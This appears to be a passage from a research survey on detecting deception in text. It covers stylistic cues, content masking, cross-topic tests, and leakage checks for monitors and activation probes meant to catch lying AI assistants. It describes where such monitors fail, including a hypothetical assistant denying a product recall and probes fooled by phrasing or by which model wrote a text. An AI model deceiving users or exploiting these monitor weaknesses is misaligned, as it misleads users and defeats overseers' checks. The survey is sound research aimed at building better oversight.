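Gröndahl and Asokan argue that one would expect these contradictions if deception itself did not affect style. A general lie detector would need cues that are similar in fake reviews, fraudulent emails, scientific papers and online discussions. Even the cues that recur most often reverse in some of these settings, and the purpose of the text usually explains the reversal better than the presence of a lie. They conclude that the published cues correlate with deception in particular collections, and suggest that detecting an intention to deceive from text alone may be impossible in principle.

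They also point out that deceivers hide different things. A person who denies a crime misrepresents the facts. Someone who calls a hotel excellent without having visited it may be right about the hotel but pretends to have been there. An internet troll may believe a comment but hide the reason for posting it. There is no obvious reason these three acts should affect pronouns or sentence length in the same way.

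As an alternative to stylistic cues, Gröndahl and Asokan propose comparing what different texts assert. Other researchers had improved a troll detector by measuring how closely a comment matched the news article it was about, on the theory that trolls cite articles misleadingly. Others had caught fake reviews by looking for near-duplicates, since spammers tend to post one message in many places. These duplicate detectors achieved F1 scores of roughly 0.5 to 0.8, but stylistic cues were tested on different datasets, so the scores don't show that comparison is more accurate. The better argument for comparison is that it relies on something connected to the misconduct, such as a misquoted source. It doesn't establish intent either, as Gröndahl and Asokan acknowledge.

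### Replies and later tests

In *Does Deception Leave a Content Independent Stylistic Trace?*, Zeng, Liu and Verma (2022) objected that if this conclusion were right, defenders would need new data and a new detector for every new scam. That would be inconvenient, but it isn't evidence that a general trace exists.

*Domain-Independent Deception* (Verma, Dershowitz and colleagues, 2024) made a stronger case by criticizing the survey's methods. Gröndahl and Asokan had not described how they searched for studies, and nine authors accounted for 15 of the 17 papers on deception that Verma and colleagues counted. The survey also omitted a meta-analysis by Hauch and colleagues that covered 79 cues in 44 studies. It found that, on average, liars expressed more negative emotion, distanced themselves more from events and used fewer words about the senses, but were not more uncertain. The overall effect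 was small and depended on the type of event and the liar's motivation, among other things. A small average effect is compatible with Gröndahl and Asokan's position, because a cue can hold on average and still reverse in a particular setting.

Verma and colleagues also argue that researchers who study one form of deception at a time are unlikely to stumble on general cues. They define deception by its effect instead of the speaker's belief. On their definition, an action deceives someone if

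P(C | K) < P(C)

C is the outcome the deceiver wants, such as a purchase, and both probabilities assume that the deceiver has acted. K adds a full and truthful explanation of what the deceiver knows. For example, an advertisement is deceptive if fewer people buy the product once they have read the explanation. This single definition does not require establishing intent, and it covers phishing emails, fraudulent job advertisements and fake news.

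The researchers assembled datasets for several such forms of deception and removed giveaways such as email metadata and the names of news sources. They found several cues with statistically significant effects and some transfer from one form to another. However, in datasets this large, even very weak cues can be significant. The phishing collection has 15,336 emails, so a correlation of about 0.016 would be significant at the usual 5% level, and a cue that weak would be useless in a monitor. Phishing emails and fraudulent job advertisements may also share features other than deceit, such as pressing the reader to act. The results weaken the claim that nothing carries over between forms of deception, but they don't show that the shared cues are caused by deception.

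In *UNIDECOR*, Velutharambath and Klinger (2023) put 14 English datasets, including court testimony, reviews, opinions and strategy games, into one format. They found no cue that behaved consistently across the datasets. The word "I", which theory links to honesty, was associated with deception in eight of the 14. Words about thinking, which liars supposedly use less, were associated with honesty in only two.

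Velutharambath and Klinger then trained a language model on each dataset and tested it on all the others. It usually did worse on datasets it wasn't trained on, and transfer was best between similar datasets. A model trained on one set of reviews reached an F1 of 0.76 on another set, but training on the second set and testing on the first gave only 0.66. Half the reviews in the first set were deceptive, so a detector that flagged every review would have scored 0.67. Some pairs of datasets gave an F1 of 0, probably more because documents were very long and lies were rare than because of the nature of deception. These results agree only partly with those of Loconte and colleagues, whose pooled accuracy on different datasets was 76.4%, well above chance. However, a different dataset can still contain the same kind of text.

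### Removing the topic from the comparison

*Understanding and Explicitly Measuring Linguistic and Stylistic Properties of Deception* (2020) reports that most classifiers of misleading news learn to separate topics, and describes two attempts by researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to avoid this. The researchers first trained models to write news typical of different levels of credibility. The models could imitate the style and language of the originals, but did less well when they also had to match a given news category and topic. This may mean that topic accounted for part of the difference between credibility levels, or only that the task had become harder.

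The researchers also trained models to rewrite deceptive news in the style of credible news and vice versa. With the topic held fixed, deceptive news was shorter, less readable, more biased and more subjective. So subject matter doesn't explain all the differences in style. But the stories were labeled as misleading or credible, not by whether the writer believed them. A careless writer who believed a false rumor could produce the same short, opinionated text as a liar.

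Velutharambath and colleagues dealt with this problem by asking writers what they believed. In the improved version of their experiment, each participant saw ten statements about matters such as food and animals, picked the one they believed most strongly, and explained why. They then wrote one argument for that statement and one for its opposite, in random order. A writer who believed that camels store water in their humps was therefore honest when arguing that they do and deceptive when arguing that the humps contain fat, even though the second claim is true. To raise the stakes, the researchers offered a bonus for convincing arguments and told participants that the texts would appear in a public forum.

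This design rules out several shortcuts because the same person writes both texts on the same subject, and a deceptive text can be true. The researchers collected 968 texts in German and 804 in English, along with 1,031 German texts from a simpler version. None of the standard cues correlated significantly with deception in any of the three collections. Classifiers that used these cues performed close to chance on topics absent from their training data, as did language models fine-tuned on the texts.

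On a dataset in which people argued for and against their own views on issues such as abortion and euthanasia, the same methods did much better, reaching F1 scores of 0.7 to 0.8, again on unseen topics. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on patterns created by how the data were collected. Another possibility is that misstating a moral conviction changes how people write, while misstating a factual belief does not. In either case, a detector can work on new topics within one dataset and still fail on another kind of deception.

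The null result does not rule out weak cues, because with 804 texts a correlation below about 0.07 would not reach significance even before correcting for the number of cues tested. Velutharambath and colleagues also suggest that writing to persuade may hide the signs of lying, because honest and dishonest advocates use the same rhetorical methods. The participants had little to lose, and the researchers accept that lies with serious consequences might look different.

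### What a monitor that reads only text can know

Language models did no better than the trained classifiers in this experiment. Velutharambath and colleagues gave several models the texts and told them that the author's intention mattered more than factual accuracy. With a simple prompt, the models called most texts honest. The smaller models called more texts deceptive when asked to reason step by step, but the best F1 scores on these collections were still only 0.53 to 0.57, excluding a prompt that led a model to flag every text as deceptive. Larger models, including GPT-4o, did not do substantially better.

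One model's explanations suggest why. It judged a deceptive argument that camels' humps contain fat to be not deceptive, explaining that the information was correct. It had compared the text with the facts, but it needed to compare it with the writer's belief, which it could not know. Language models have improved a great deal since, but a better judge would face the same obstacle.

The obstacle can be stated exactly. Let X be the text that a monitor reads, and suppose that deceptive and honest speakers produce any given text with equal probability:

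P(X | deceptive) = P(X | honest)

Any score the monitor calculates from X then has the same distribution in both groups, so its AUROC is 0.5 regardless of how the monitor works. Real lies and honest statements rarely match this closely, and in narrow settings the two distributions clearly differ. But the evidence from human writers gives no reason to expect the same difference on every subject. A text-only monitor that scores well on one kind of lie therefore needs testing on others before anyone relies on it.

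A monitor can avoid this limit by reading more than the answer. It could compare the answer with the model's written reasoning, a record of its actions or, as cross-context consistency does, its replies to rewordings of the same question.

Monitors can also avoid the limit by reading a model's activations. These depend on the model's instructions, the whole conversation, the words it has written so far, and what it learned in training. Two models can therefore produce the same sentence with different activations, as with the pair of models that both denied having a hidden goal. This advantage disappears if the activations come from a second model that reads only the finished answer, because everything in them then comes from the text.

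The failure of verbal cues in human writing therefore leaves open whether activations hold a general trace of deception. Even if they do, a given probe might not find it. Wang describes an experiment by Kulumba and colleagues (2026), who trained authorship models from the same starting point on the same data, changing only the method of comparing texts. The proportion of correct matches that appeared in a model's top 20 results was 0.121 with one method and 0.497 with another. Yet linear probes could read stylistic features such as punctuation density and function-word frequency equally well at every layer of every model. The model with poor results therefore contained the stylistic information but used it badly, and a probe that misses a lie could likewise be failing to use information that is present in the activations.

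## Masking content words

A researcher can hide a text's topic before extracting features, instead of choosing features that reveal little about it. Content masking does this by replacing the words that carry the topic with placeholders and leaving the rest in place. This particularly helps with character n-grams, because the same sequence can come from grammar or from topic words. Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar as a behavioral biometric*, give the example of "f th", which occurs in both "if the" and "grief therapy". Masking "grief" and "therapy" leaves only the grammatical source.

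### Text distortion and POSNoise

*Authorship Attribution Using Text Distortion* (Stamatatos, 2017) introduced a method that needs only a list of the k most frequent words in the language. For English, the list comes from the British National Corpus, a large sample of British English. The algorithm splits a text into tokens and looks each one up, ignoring capital letters. It keeps punctuation and any token on the list. In every other token, it replaces each letter with an asterisk and each digit with "#". A second version uses one asterisk for a whole run of letters and one "#" for a whole run of digits, which also hides the word's length.

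The value of k determines how much of the topic remains. At k = 0, only word lengths, punctuation and the format of numbers are visible. At k = 100, function words reappear. At k = 1,000, common content words such as "car" and "market" also reappear.

Text distortion treats all infrequent words alike, so at low k it hides "therefore" along with "operator". *POSNoise* (Halvani and Graner, 2021) uses a grammatical list instead of a frequency list. It keeps function words, contractions, general adverbs such as "almost", verbs with little meaning such as "get", and linking phrases such as "in contrast". It then tags the remaining words by part of speech and replaces nouns, names, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with a symbol for their class. It also replaces numbers written in digits but keeps those written as words, because the choice between "one hundred" and "one-hundred" may be an author's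 habit.

The table applies both methods to one sentence.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Original | `In March the company recalled 4,000 heaters.` |
| Text distortion, k = 100, one asterisk per letter | `In ***** the ******* ******** #,### *******.` |
| Text distortion, k = 100, one asterisk per word | `In * the * * #,# *.` |
| POSNoise | `In § the # Ø µ #.` |

In the last row, § stands for a name, # for a common noun, Ø for a verb and µ for a number. POSNoise therefore preserves the sentence's grammatical pattern, which text distortion mostly hides.

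### Gains and costs in authorship attribution

Stamatatos tested text distortion on *Guardian* articles by 13 authors, using a classifier that identified the author from character n-gram counts. When the training and test articles were on different topics, the version with one asterisk per letter raised accuracy from 66.2% to 75.1%. When the training articles were book reviews and the test articles were opinion pieces, accuracy rose from 39.4% to 58.9%.

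Masking lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 78.2% on business news by ten authors who each tended to write about particular subjects. The difference was not statistically significant, and some of it may come from losing topic words that identified the author. "Prague", for example, appeared in 74 articles in that collection, all by the same author.

The best value of k also depended on the test. For the version with one asterisk per word, it was 4,000 on the business news but averaged 283 on *Guardian* articles with changing topics. A developer who tunes a mask on familiar subjects will therefore tend to leave too much of the topic visible. In the *Guardian* experiments, Stamatatos avoided this by choosing k on a topic that appeared in neither the training nor the test articles.

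Some content words do more harm than others. Wang describes an experiment in which Sundararajan and Woodard masked different kinds of noun in *Guardian* articles before giving them to a model of character sequences. Masking only proper nouns, such as the names of people and places, raised accuracy from 70.41% to 80.30% across topics and from 69.84% to 82.56% across genres. Masking all common nouns left accuracy across topics almost unchanged, at 69.10%, but cut it from 64.77% to 50.47% on film reviews, where the domain did not change. Common nouns evidently reflect an author's choice of words as well as the topic, whereas names mostly reflect the topic. Brad and colleagues (2022) found that neural networks for authorship verification also relied too heavily on names. Networks trained on text with the names removed scored better and transferred better to a dark-web forum.

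Halvani and Graner compared POSNoise with text distortion using six verification systems on seven collections. POSNoise was more accurate in 34 of the 42 comparisons, but Wang notes that systems mostly scored lower with it than on unmasked text. According to Nini and colleagues, POSNoise clearly helped when the domain changed and often hurt when it did not. A lower score isn't necessarily a reason to avoid masking, since some of the accuracy on unmasked text may have come from the topic.

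Masked text can still reveal its topic. Halvani and Graner trained a classifier to recognize the topics of news stories and online questions after masking. POSNoise lowered its accuracy by up to about 35 percentage points. But a classifier given only function words still identified the topic of BBC news stories 70% of the time, choosing among five topics, and did about as well as a classifier given the POSNoise versions. With text distortion, accuracy in both authorship verification and topic recognition rose as k increased, so some of the apparent gain in verification probably came from the topic.

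### Learned encoders and learned masks

Many newer authorship systems use an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, trained to give similar lists to texts by the same author. Fixed masks have mostly made these systems worse. In a study by Fincke and Boschee (2024) that Wang describes, the system was given a text and had to find others by the same author. Masking content words by part of speech reduced the share of searches with a correct match in the top eight from 0.225 to 0.199 when the genre changed, and from 0.570 to 0.459 when the search covered one genre at a time.

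Kim and colleagues (2025) compared fixed masks with a learned one. On a similar retrieval measure, their encoder scored 22.60 out of 100 without masking, 19.14 with a part-of-speech mask and 10.34 with a mask based on a list of common words. It scored 24.66 with the learned mask, which uses probabilities instead of a fixed rule to decide what counts as content.

The difference between simple models and encoders may come from how they use context. A model that counts n-grams treats each one as separate evidence, so a mask just removes some of the unreliable evidence. An encoder interprets each word using its neighbors and has usually learned from ordinary sentences, so placeholders may also make the remaining words less informative. Wang suggests another explanation, that the result depends on how much of the author's own word choice a mask removes along with the topic. This would explain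 the learned mask's success if that mask spared more of the useful words.

The existing studies can't settle the matter because they differ in model, mask and task. Testing several masks on several kinds of model, using the same texts, would help. Until then, evidence that a mask improves a word-count classifier is only weak evidence that it would help a language model judge transcripts.

### Masking human lies

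Sánchez-Junquera, Villaseñor-Pineda and colleagues (2020), in *Masking domain-specific information for cross-domain deception detection*, applied text distortion to fake reviews and insincere essays. Their mask keeps words that are common in both the training domain and the target domain, and about equally common in each. It ranks each word w by

FCE(w) = log [ P_S(w) × P_T(w) / ( |P_S(w) − P_T(w)| + β ) ]

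P_S(w) is the share of texts in the training domain that contain the word w, P_T(w) is the share in the target domain, and β is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Between hotel and doctor reviews, "my" ranked first and "spa" ranked 2,381st, so the mask kept "my" and hid "spa". The calculation doesn't require texts labeled as honest or deceptive, so it would be practical for a monitor with plenty of unlabeled transcripts.

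The mask improved F1 for all 12 pairs of domains. The largest gain came from training on doctor reviews and testing on hotel reviews, where F1 was 0.379 without masking, 0.540 with a mask based on frequent English words, and 0.666 with a mask based on the formula. With training on hotel reviews and testing on restaurant reviews, the formula-based mask raised F1 only from 0.761 to 0.793.

After masking, numbers and parentheses were among the strongest signs of a genuine hotel or restaurant review, while "my" and "I was" were signs of a fake. Masking hid the amount of a price but not that the reviewer had mentioned one. Vogler and Pearl (2019) likewise found that measures of specific detail were most useful when the training texts differed greatly in content from the test texts.

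But the genuine reviews came from real customers and the fakes from paid online workers, so these cues may distinguish customers from workers. The essays avoid this problem because each participant wrote both sincere and insincere ones, but F1 on the essays with the formula-based mask was only 0.58 to 0.67. Even if the cues in the reviews do come from deception, they probably reflect a lack of first-hand experience, and an assistant that lies about a document it has just read doesn't lack information.

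### What masking removes from a lie

Suppose a customer-service assistant has read a notice that the company has recalled a heater. When a customer asks about a recall, the assistant replies, "No, the company has not recalled this heater." POSNoise turns this into `No, the # has not Ø this #.` Another customer asks whether a newer model has replaced the heater, and the assistant truthfully replies, "No, the company has not replaced this heater." POSNoise produces the same string. Text distortion with one asterisk per letter also makes the two replies identical, because "recalled" and "replaced" both have eight letters.

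A detector that reads only the masked replies must give them the same score. It could still learn from "No" and "not" that denials are suspicious, which would work well on a dataset where most lies are denials. It would then flag the honest reply about the replacement and miss a false assurance such as "Yes, you can keep using it."

Masking only names, the safest option in authorship work, can still hide whether a reply is true. If the company has recalled one heater model but not another, the truth of the reply depends on which one it names. With the name masked, the sentence could be a lie about one product or an honest statement about the other.

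Whether a reply is a lie depends on how its claim relates to the speaker's beliefs, and masking content words removes the claim. Masking can therefore test whether liars leave traces in their style, but it can't isolate lying.

A monitor could instead compare the statement with the belief before discarding the content. For example, it could ask the assistant the same question under a neutral prompt, check whether the two answers agree, and pass only the result to a classifier. The comparison would use the word "heater", but the classifier would never receive it. This design depends on the neutral prompt revealing what the assistant believes, which it may not do if the assistant lies consistently.

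### Masked text and activations

Masking creates a further problem for probes, which read activations rather than text. A researcher would have to run the model again on the masked conversation, and the new activations would come from a model reading `No, the # has not Ø this #.` rather than from a model telling a customer something it has reason to believe is false.

How much the activations change depends on where the placeholders are. The activations at each token reflect only the text up to that token, so if the researcher masks only the reply, the activations at "No" stay the same, but those from the first placeholder onward change. If the researcher also masks the customer's question and the recall notice, the activations at "No" change too, and the model has no information about what it is denying.

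A probe may also react to the placeholders themselves. von Klinski and colleagues found that some published lie detectors partly track how likely a response is. They tested this by using a scoring rule that rewarded false answers and example questions answered wrongly under that rule, so that a false answer to the next question was more likely than the true one. A sentence full of placeholder symbols is very unlikely text, so masking could shift such a probe's score for reasons unrelated to deception.

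Ignoring the original activations at content words would avoid rerunning the model, but it wouldn't remove the content. When the model processes "this" in the assistant's reply, its activations can already contain information about the recall, the company and the customer's question. Removing that information requires changing the activations directly, as in concept erasure, which a later section covers.

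### Comparing full, masked and content-only text

Masking is still useful for showing what a detector could have learned. A developer can train and test one text classifier on full transcripts, a second on masked transcripts, and a third on the content words alone. Training a separate classifier on masked text matters because a detector trained on ordinary text may fail there simply because the text looks strange. The table lists the most likely interpretation of each pattern of scores.

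| Full text | Masked text | Content words only | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Near chance | Style, format or the source of the text predicts the label |
| High | Near chance | High | The subject predicts the label |
| High | High | High | Either kind of cue is enough, and the full-text detector may use one or both |
| High | Near chance | Near chance | The detector needs whole statements, as it would to compare claims with beliefs |

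The third pattern occurs in authorship research. In a study cited by Wang, Zhu and Jurgens tested models on Amazon reviews and found an F1 of 0.831 with the full text, 0.786 with the content masked and 0.795 with content alone. The high score on masked text showed that style was informative, but not that the full-text model relied on it.

The same comparison can help evaluate probes without rerunning the monitored model. If a classifier given only the content words does as well as the probe on the same transcripts, the probe's score is no evidence that it detects deception. The content-only classifier can also expose a flawed benchmark (see the next section).

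A related experiment replaced harmful content instead of masking it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the activations of open models to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-back requests from the same datasets. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of each request while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as harmful.

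When GPT-4o also paraphrased the harmless requests to change their form, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, which shows that the probes depended heavily on phrasing. The paraphrases may have resembled the ordinary training requests in several ways, so this result doesn't show which aspect of the phrasing mattered. The probes also responded to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process". The models did have the relevant information, because they classified at least 96.5% of the requests correctly when the researchers asked them whether a request was harmful.

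These probes made the opposite error from the finance detector. They relied on the form of a request, although whether a request is harmful depends largely on its content. Masking the content would have left the form in place and might have made the probes look robust. A deception monitor could also score high on masked text because the lies share a template.

The researchers also found that a naive Bayes classifier that counted short word sequences scored between 84% and 100% on held-out requests, nearly matching the probes. The datasets were therefore easy to solve from wording alone, though this doesn't prove that the probes used the same words. By contrast, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that a classifier based on word frequencies did significantly worse than the best probe at identifying high-stakes conversations, even though both were trained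 on the same synthetic conversations. That comparison used separate evaluation datasets, while the naive Bayes test requests came from the same datasets as the training requests. A word-count classifier can match a probe on familiar data and still do worse when the data change, so a developer should compare the two on both kinds of data.

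## Cross-topic tests and checks for leakage

Authorship researchers mainly use three designs to measure how much a classifier depends on its training material. In a same-topic test, the training and test texts cover the same subjects. A cross-topic test uses subjects that were absent from training, ideally in the same genre. A cross-genre test changes the kind of text, for instance from essays to emails.

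### Holding out a topic or a genre

The *Guardian* articles in the masking experiments come from a collection that includes opinion articles by 13 columnists on politics, culture, the UK and world affairs. *On the Robustness of Authorship Attribution Based on Character N-gram Features*, by Stamatatos, used it to study changes of topic and genre. In *Cross-Topic Authorship Attribution*, Sapkota, Solorio and colleagues (2014) cut some of these articles into short pieces and measured how much accuracy dropped on a new topic. A classifier using character trigrams was right 75.1% of the time when trained and tested on one topic, but 45.9% when trained on one topic and tested on another. With content words instead of trigrams, accuracy fell from 64.0% to 21.5%. The change of topic may not explain the whole drop, because pieces of the same article could appear in both the training and test sets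 in the same-topic condition.

A single held-out topic may be unusually easy or hard. *Author Attribution Evaluation with Novel Topic Cross-Validation* (Schein, Caver and colleagues) therefore held out each topic in turn, using *New York Times* articles by 15 writers on 23 topics. Accuracy in identifying the writer was 98.4% with a random split and averaged 72.7% on held-out topics, ranging from 45.9% on theater to 100% on three others. Nearly all the articles on each of those three topics came from a single writer, so the perfect scores may only mean that these writers were easy to recognize.

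With two writers and four topics, accuracy fell from 99.5% on same-topic tests to 69.5% on cross-topic tests. But 1,467 of one writer's 1,500 articles were about dance, so holding out dance removed almost all of that writer's training examples. For this reason, Schein and colleagues warn against comparing the two kinds of test directly.

The number of topics also matters because the standard error of the average score is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores across topics and n is the number of topics. The standard error was 0.17 with four topics and 0.034 with 23. With four topics, even a 20-point improvement in accuracy would not have been statistically significant, although the dataset had 3,000 articles.

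The experiment with 21 students gives a cleaner comparison because each student wrote on all six topics in all six genres. *Person Identification from Text and Speech Genre Samples* (Goldstein-Stewart, Winder and Sabin, 2009) reports the accuracies mentioned earlier, 94% with a topic held out and 82% with a genre held out, compared with about 5% for guessing. Each test document in the held-out-topic experiment combined everything a student had produced on that topic, about 3,700 words on average, which is far more text than a deception monitor usually has to judge.

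The same study shows that features that raise accuracy in one test can lower it in another. Adding five topic words ("catholic", "church", "marijuana", "marriage" and "school") raised accuracy from 60% to 67% when the training and test documents covered all the topics. With a topic held out, the same words lowered accuracy from 87% to 65%. When marijuana was the held-out topic, accuracy fell from 95% to 29%, and removing the word "marijuana" brought it back to 90%. The word was rare in the training texts but common in the test texts, so the classifier tended to attribute many of the test texts to the same student.

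The difficulty of a held-out test also depends on what remains in the training data. Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues tested whether a classifier could identify students from interview transcripts after training on other genres. It identified every student when trained on all five other genres, which included transcripts of group discussions. When they trained only on the four written genres, accuracy fell to 29%. The second classifier had less training text, but the main difference was probably that it had seen no transcribed speech.

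### The topic confusion task

*The Topic Confusion Task* separates errors caused by the change of topic from those caused by weak style features. The experiment uses articles by 12 *Guardian* columnists, split into two groups of six. In the training set, group 1's articles are all about one topic, such as politics, and group 2's are all about another, such as society. In the test set, the groups swap topics. Articles on two other topics serve only to tune the classifier.

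A classifier that follows the topic will attribute a group 1 article about society to someone in group 2, which is a cross-group error. Choosing the wrong person within the right group is a same-group error, which suggests that the features don't distinguish the writers well enough. The table gives results as percentages, averaged over 100 random arrangements of authors and topics, with accuracy on an ordinary cross-topic test for comparison.

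| Features or method | Correct | Same-group error | Cross-group error | Ordinary cross-topic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style measures, such as function words and punctuation | 63.1 | 15.7 | 21.2 | 61.2 |
| Part-of-speech sequences | 72.0 | 11.5 | 16.6 | 71.0 |
| Word sequences | 62.5 | 7.9 | 29.6 | 77.7 |
| Word sequences after text distortion | 76.8 | 7.9 | 15.3 | 77.9 |
| A language model for each author, based on BERT | 52.1 | 8.4 | 39.6 | 71.1 |
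| Guessing | 8.3 | 41.7 | 50.0 | 7.7 |

Some cross-group errors would occur even if topic had no influence. Each article has five wrong candidates in the author's own group and six in the other, so mistakes unrelated to topic should produce about 1.2 cross-group errors for every same-group error. For the style measures, the expected cross-group error is therefore 18.8%, close to the actual 21.2%, so most of their mistakes come from weak features. For word sequences, the expected cross-group error is 9.5%, but the actual error is 29.6%. Text distortion halved the cross-group error and left the same-group error unchanged, as expected if it mainly removed topic cues.

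These differences don't show up in the ordinary cross-topic test. The BERT method and part-of-speech sequences both score about 71% on it, although the BERT method makes more than twice as many cross-group errors. Word sequences score higher than part-of-speech sequences in the ordinary test, but lower when the topics are exchanged. An unfamiliar topic in the ordinary test mostly leaves a topic-dependent classifier without its usual cue, whereas in the topic confusion task the cue points to the wrong authors.

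### When a cross-topic test isn't cross-topic

Topics with different labels can have similar content. If the training set contains texts about restaurants and the test set contains texts about cooking, a classifier can reuse what it learned about food. Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024) call this topic leakage in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*. They looked for it in fan fiction from PAN, a series of text analysis competitions.

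PAN's organizers treat each fandom as a domain. In PAN's *Cross-Domain Authorship Attribution 2018*, the texts of unknown authorship all came from one fandom, and the candidates' known texts came from others. *Cross-Domain Authorship Attribution 2019* made the task harder by adding texts whose authors might not be among the candidates. *Overview of the cross-domain authorship verification task at PAN 2021* (Kestemont, Manjavacas and colleagues, 2021) describes a later task in which systems had to judge texts by authors they had never encountered, in a new domain. Wang reports that the best AUROC that year was 0.99. However, the organizers describe a fandom as a mixture of topic and literary genre, so the score measures transfer between fandoms rather than independence from topic.

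Sawatphol and colleagues built a content-only model that hides the most frequent words and compares two texts by the words that remain. They expected it to do badly if the test was truly cross-topic. On random selections of 70 fandoms, with different fandoms in training and testing, it reached an AUROC of 0.961, close to the 0.966 for character n-grams. Some fandoms treated as separate were closely related. One split had *X-Men: Evolution* in training and *X-Men: The Movie* in the test, and another separated *Star Wars* from *Star Wars: The Clone Wars*.

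To reduce the overlap, the researchers converted each story into an embedding and averaged the embeddings for each fandom. They began with the fandom least similar to the others, and then repeatedly added the one with the lowest leakage score:

leakage score = mean(S) × max(S)

S is the set of similarities between a candidate fandom and those already selected. Including the maximum helps exclude a fandom that closely resembles one selected fandom but few of the others. In the resulting set of 70, the most similar pair of training and test fandoms had a similarity of 0.872, compared with 0.971 in the random selections.

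On an overall score that averages AUROC with three other measures, the content-only model fell from 0.874 to 0.852, a statistically significant drop. Character n-grams barely changed, from 0.927 to 0.926. The ranking of the five methods was also more consistent between test splits, with an average rank correlation of 0.92 instead of 0.86 (1 means the same order every time). In the random selections, either character n-grams or a text-compression method could rank first, depending on which fandoms were drawn. The correlation was only 0.84 when the researchers kept 100 fandoms, so the benefit has limits.

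Even after this selection, the content-only model's AUROC was 0.950, so overlap between training and test fandoms can't explain most of its success. A likelier reason is how the test pairs were made. Wang notes that in the PAN data, two texts by the same author are more alike in topic than two texts by different authors. A model that compares vocabulary can exploit this even on fandoms absent from its training data. Some of the score may also be legitimate, because content words partly reflect the author, as the masking experiments showed. Auditing the split between training and test data can't confirm or rule out either explanation.

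The HIATUS program, run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, controls genre more directly. Recruited authors each wrote in five genres: board-game reviews, instructions, citizen journalism, forum posts about literature, and forum posts about science and technology. A system receives a text in one genre and must find others by the same author. All the correct matches are in the other four genres, so the system can't succeed by looking for texts in the same genre. An author might still return to a favorite subject in several genres, so this design needs a separate check for topic.

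### Spreading the training data over several topics

The choice of training topics matters too. As described earlier, Sapkota and colleagues found, using the 21 students' texts, that four training documents per author worked better when they came from different topics. The gain was largest for character trigrams on interview transcripts, from 18.84% to 26.35%, but on chat messages the same features improved only from 24.39% to 25.17%.

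Part of the gain may have come from having samples of each student's writing from several occasions, rather than from the variety of topics. Each student had written only one text per topic in each genre, so the four documents on a single topic must have been pieces of one text, while those on different topics came from four separate texts.

The amount of data mattered more. In a separate experiment that used all the available text, training on five topics instead of one raised accuracy on the interviews from 25.46% to 56.35%, about the same as training on the test topic itself. The equivalent for a deception monitor would be to collect lies on many subjects, with several scenarios per subject. This would make any one subject less useful as a cue, but it wouldn't help if all the lies followed the same kind of instruction.

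### Five checks for a deception monitor

The table defines five checks for leakage. Three cover subject matter and draw on the authorship designs. The other two cover the source model and the wording, and draw on the shortcuts found in lie detectors.

| Check | Data it needs | Pass | Fail | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out subject | Lies and honest answers on every subject, preferably many subjects | Scores on unseen subjects are close to those on familiar ones | Scores fall sharply on unseen subjects | Whether the detector uses a cue common to all the subjects, such as an instruction to lie |
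| Content-only baseline | The same transcripts, reduced to subject labels, topic words or users' questions | The baseline scores near 0.5 | The baseline approaches the detector's score | Whether the detector actually uses the subject |
| Swapped pairing | Lies on the mostly honest subjects, and honest answers on the mostly deceptive ones | The score stays close to the original | The score falls sharply, especially below 0.5 | Whether the detector uses cues that were not swapped |
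| Same-source control | Lies and honest answers from each model | The score holds within each model | The score within each model falls toward 0.5 | Whether prompts or scenarios reveal the label |
| Matched words | The same statement made deceptively and honestly | Deceptive uses score higher than honest ones | The two uses score about the same | Whether the detector works on lies in ordinary use |

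Suppose a developer has 600 deceptive and 600 honest transcripts. The deceptive set has 300 transcripts about medicine, 240 about finance and 60 about code, while the honest set has 60 about medicine, 240 about finance and 300 about code. Most of the lies come from a model trained to deceive, and most of the honest answers come from the original version of that model. A probe trained on this data has an AUROC of 0.85 on a random fifth of the transcripts. The scores here and below are invented to show how the checks work.

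**Content-only baseline.** This check takes the least work, so it should probably come first. A rule that ranks medicine above finance and finance above code puts the deceptive transcript higher in 65% of pairs and ties in 26%, so its AUROC is 0.65 + 0.26/2 = 0.78. The rule gets most of the probe's apparent performance without detecting deception. The developer can't attribute the remaining 0.07 to detecting deception either, because the probe may be using other cues and may not be using the subject at all. A second baseline could use only the users' questions. It would pick up cues that a subject label misses, while leaving out the assistant's claims, which are part of the lie.

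**Held-out subject.** The developer trains the probe on two subjects, tests it on the third and repeats this for each subject. The AUROC is 0.74 on medicine, 0.76 on finance and 0.61 on code. Each test covers a single subject, so a rule based only on the subject would score 0.5. The probe has evidently learned something besides the subject, though it may not be deception. The average AUROC is 0.70, but with only three subjects, the 95% confidence interval for the average across subjects in general runs from about 0.50 to 0.91. Adding more transcripts on the same three subjects would barely narrow this interval.

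The developer should also look for leakage between the subjects. A conversation about health insurance may be labeled finance but contain many medical terms, and one about billing software for a clinic could belong to all three subjects. Comparing average embeddings, as Sawatphol and colleagues did, would show which groups are close, but with only three subjects it would be more practical to read the borderline transcripts and remove them.

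**Swapped pairing.** The original probe learned mainly from lies about medicine and honest answers about code. The developer reverses this pairing by testing the probe on lies about code and honest answers about medicine. The random fifth contains only about 12 of each, so the developer would need to collect more. The probe's AUROC is 0.34 on the swapped pairs and 0.97 on lies about medicine and honest answers about code. It is 0.76 when the lie and the honest answer are on the same subject, so the probe does respond to something besides the subject. But the subject outweighs that other signal in about two-thirds of the swapped pairs.

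A deception monitor has only two classes, so the developer can't count same-group and cross-group errors as in the topic confusion task. The comparison within a subject serves a similar purpose. If the swapped score had been 0.5, the probe might have learned nothing, or the effects of the subject and a real sign of deception might have canceled out. A high score within each subject would suggest the second explanation.

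**Same-source control.** The developer now collects lies and honest answers from both models on all three subjects, and compares transcripts only within the same subject and model. The AUROC falls from 0.76 to 0.58. Much of the probe's apparent success at detecting deception came from recognizing the model that had been trained to deceive. This also explains the fairly good results on held-out subjects, because that model's habits are similar whether it discusses medicine or code. Lin and colleagues found a more extreme version of this problem in their sandbagging probes. The developer should check directly whether the probe separates the two models' honest answers, since the score could also have fallen because the new lies are harder to detect.

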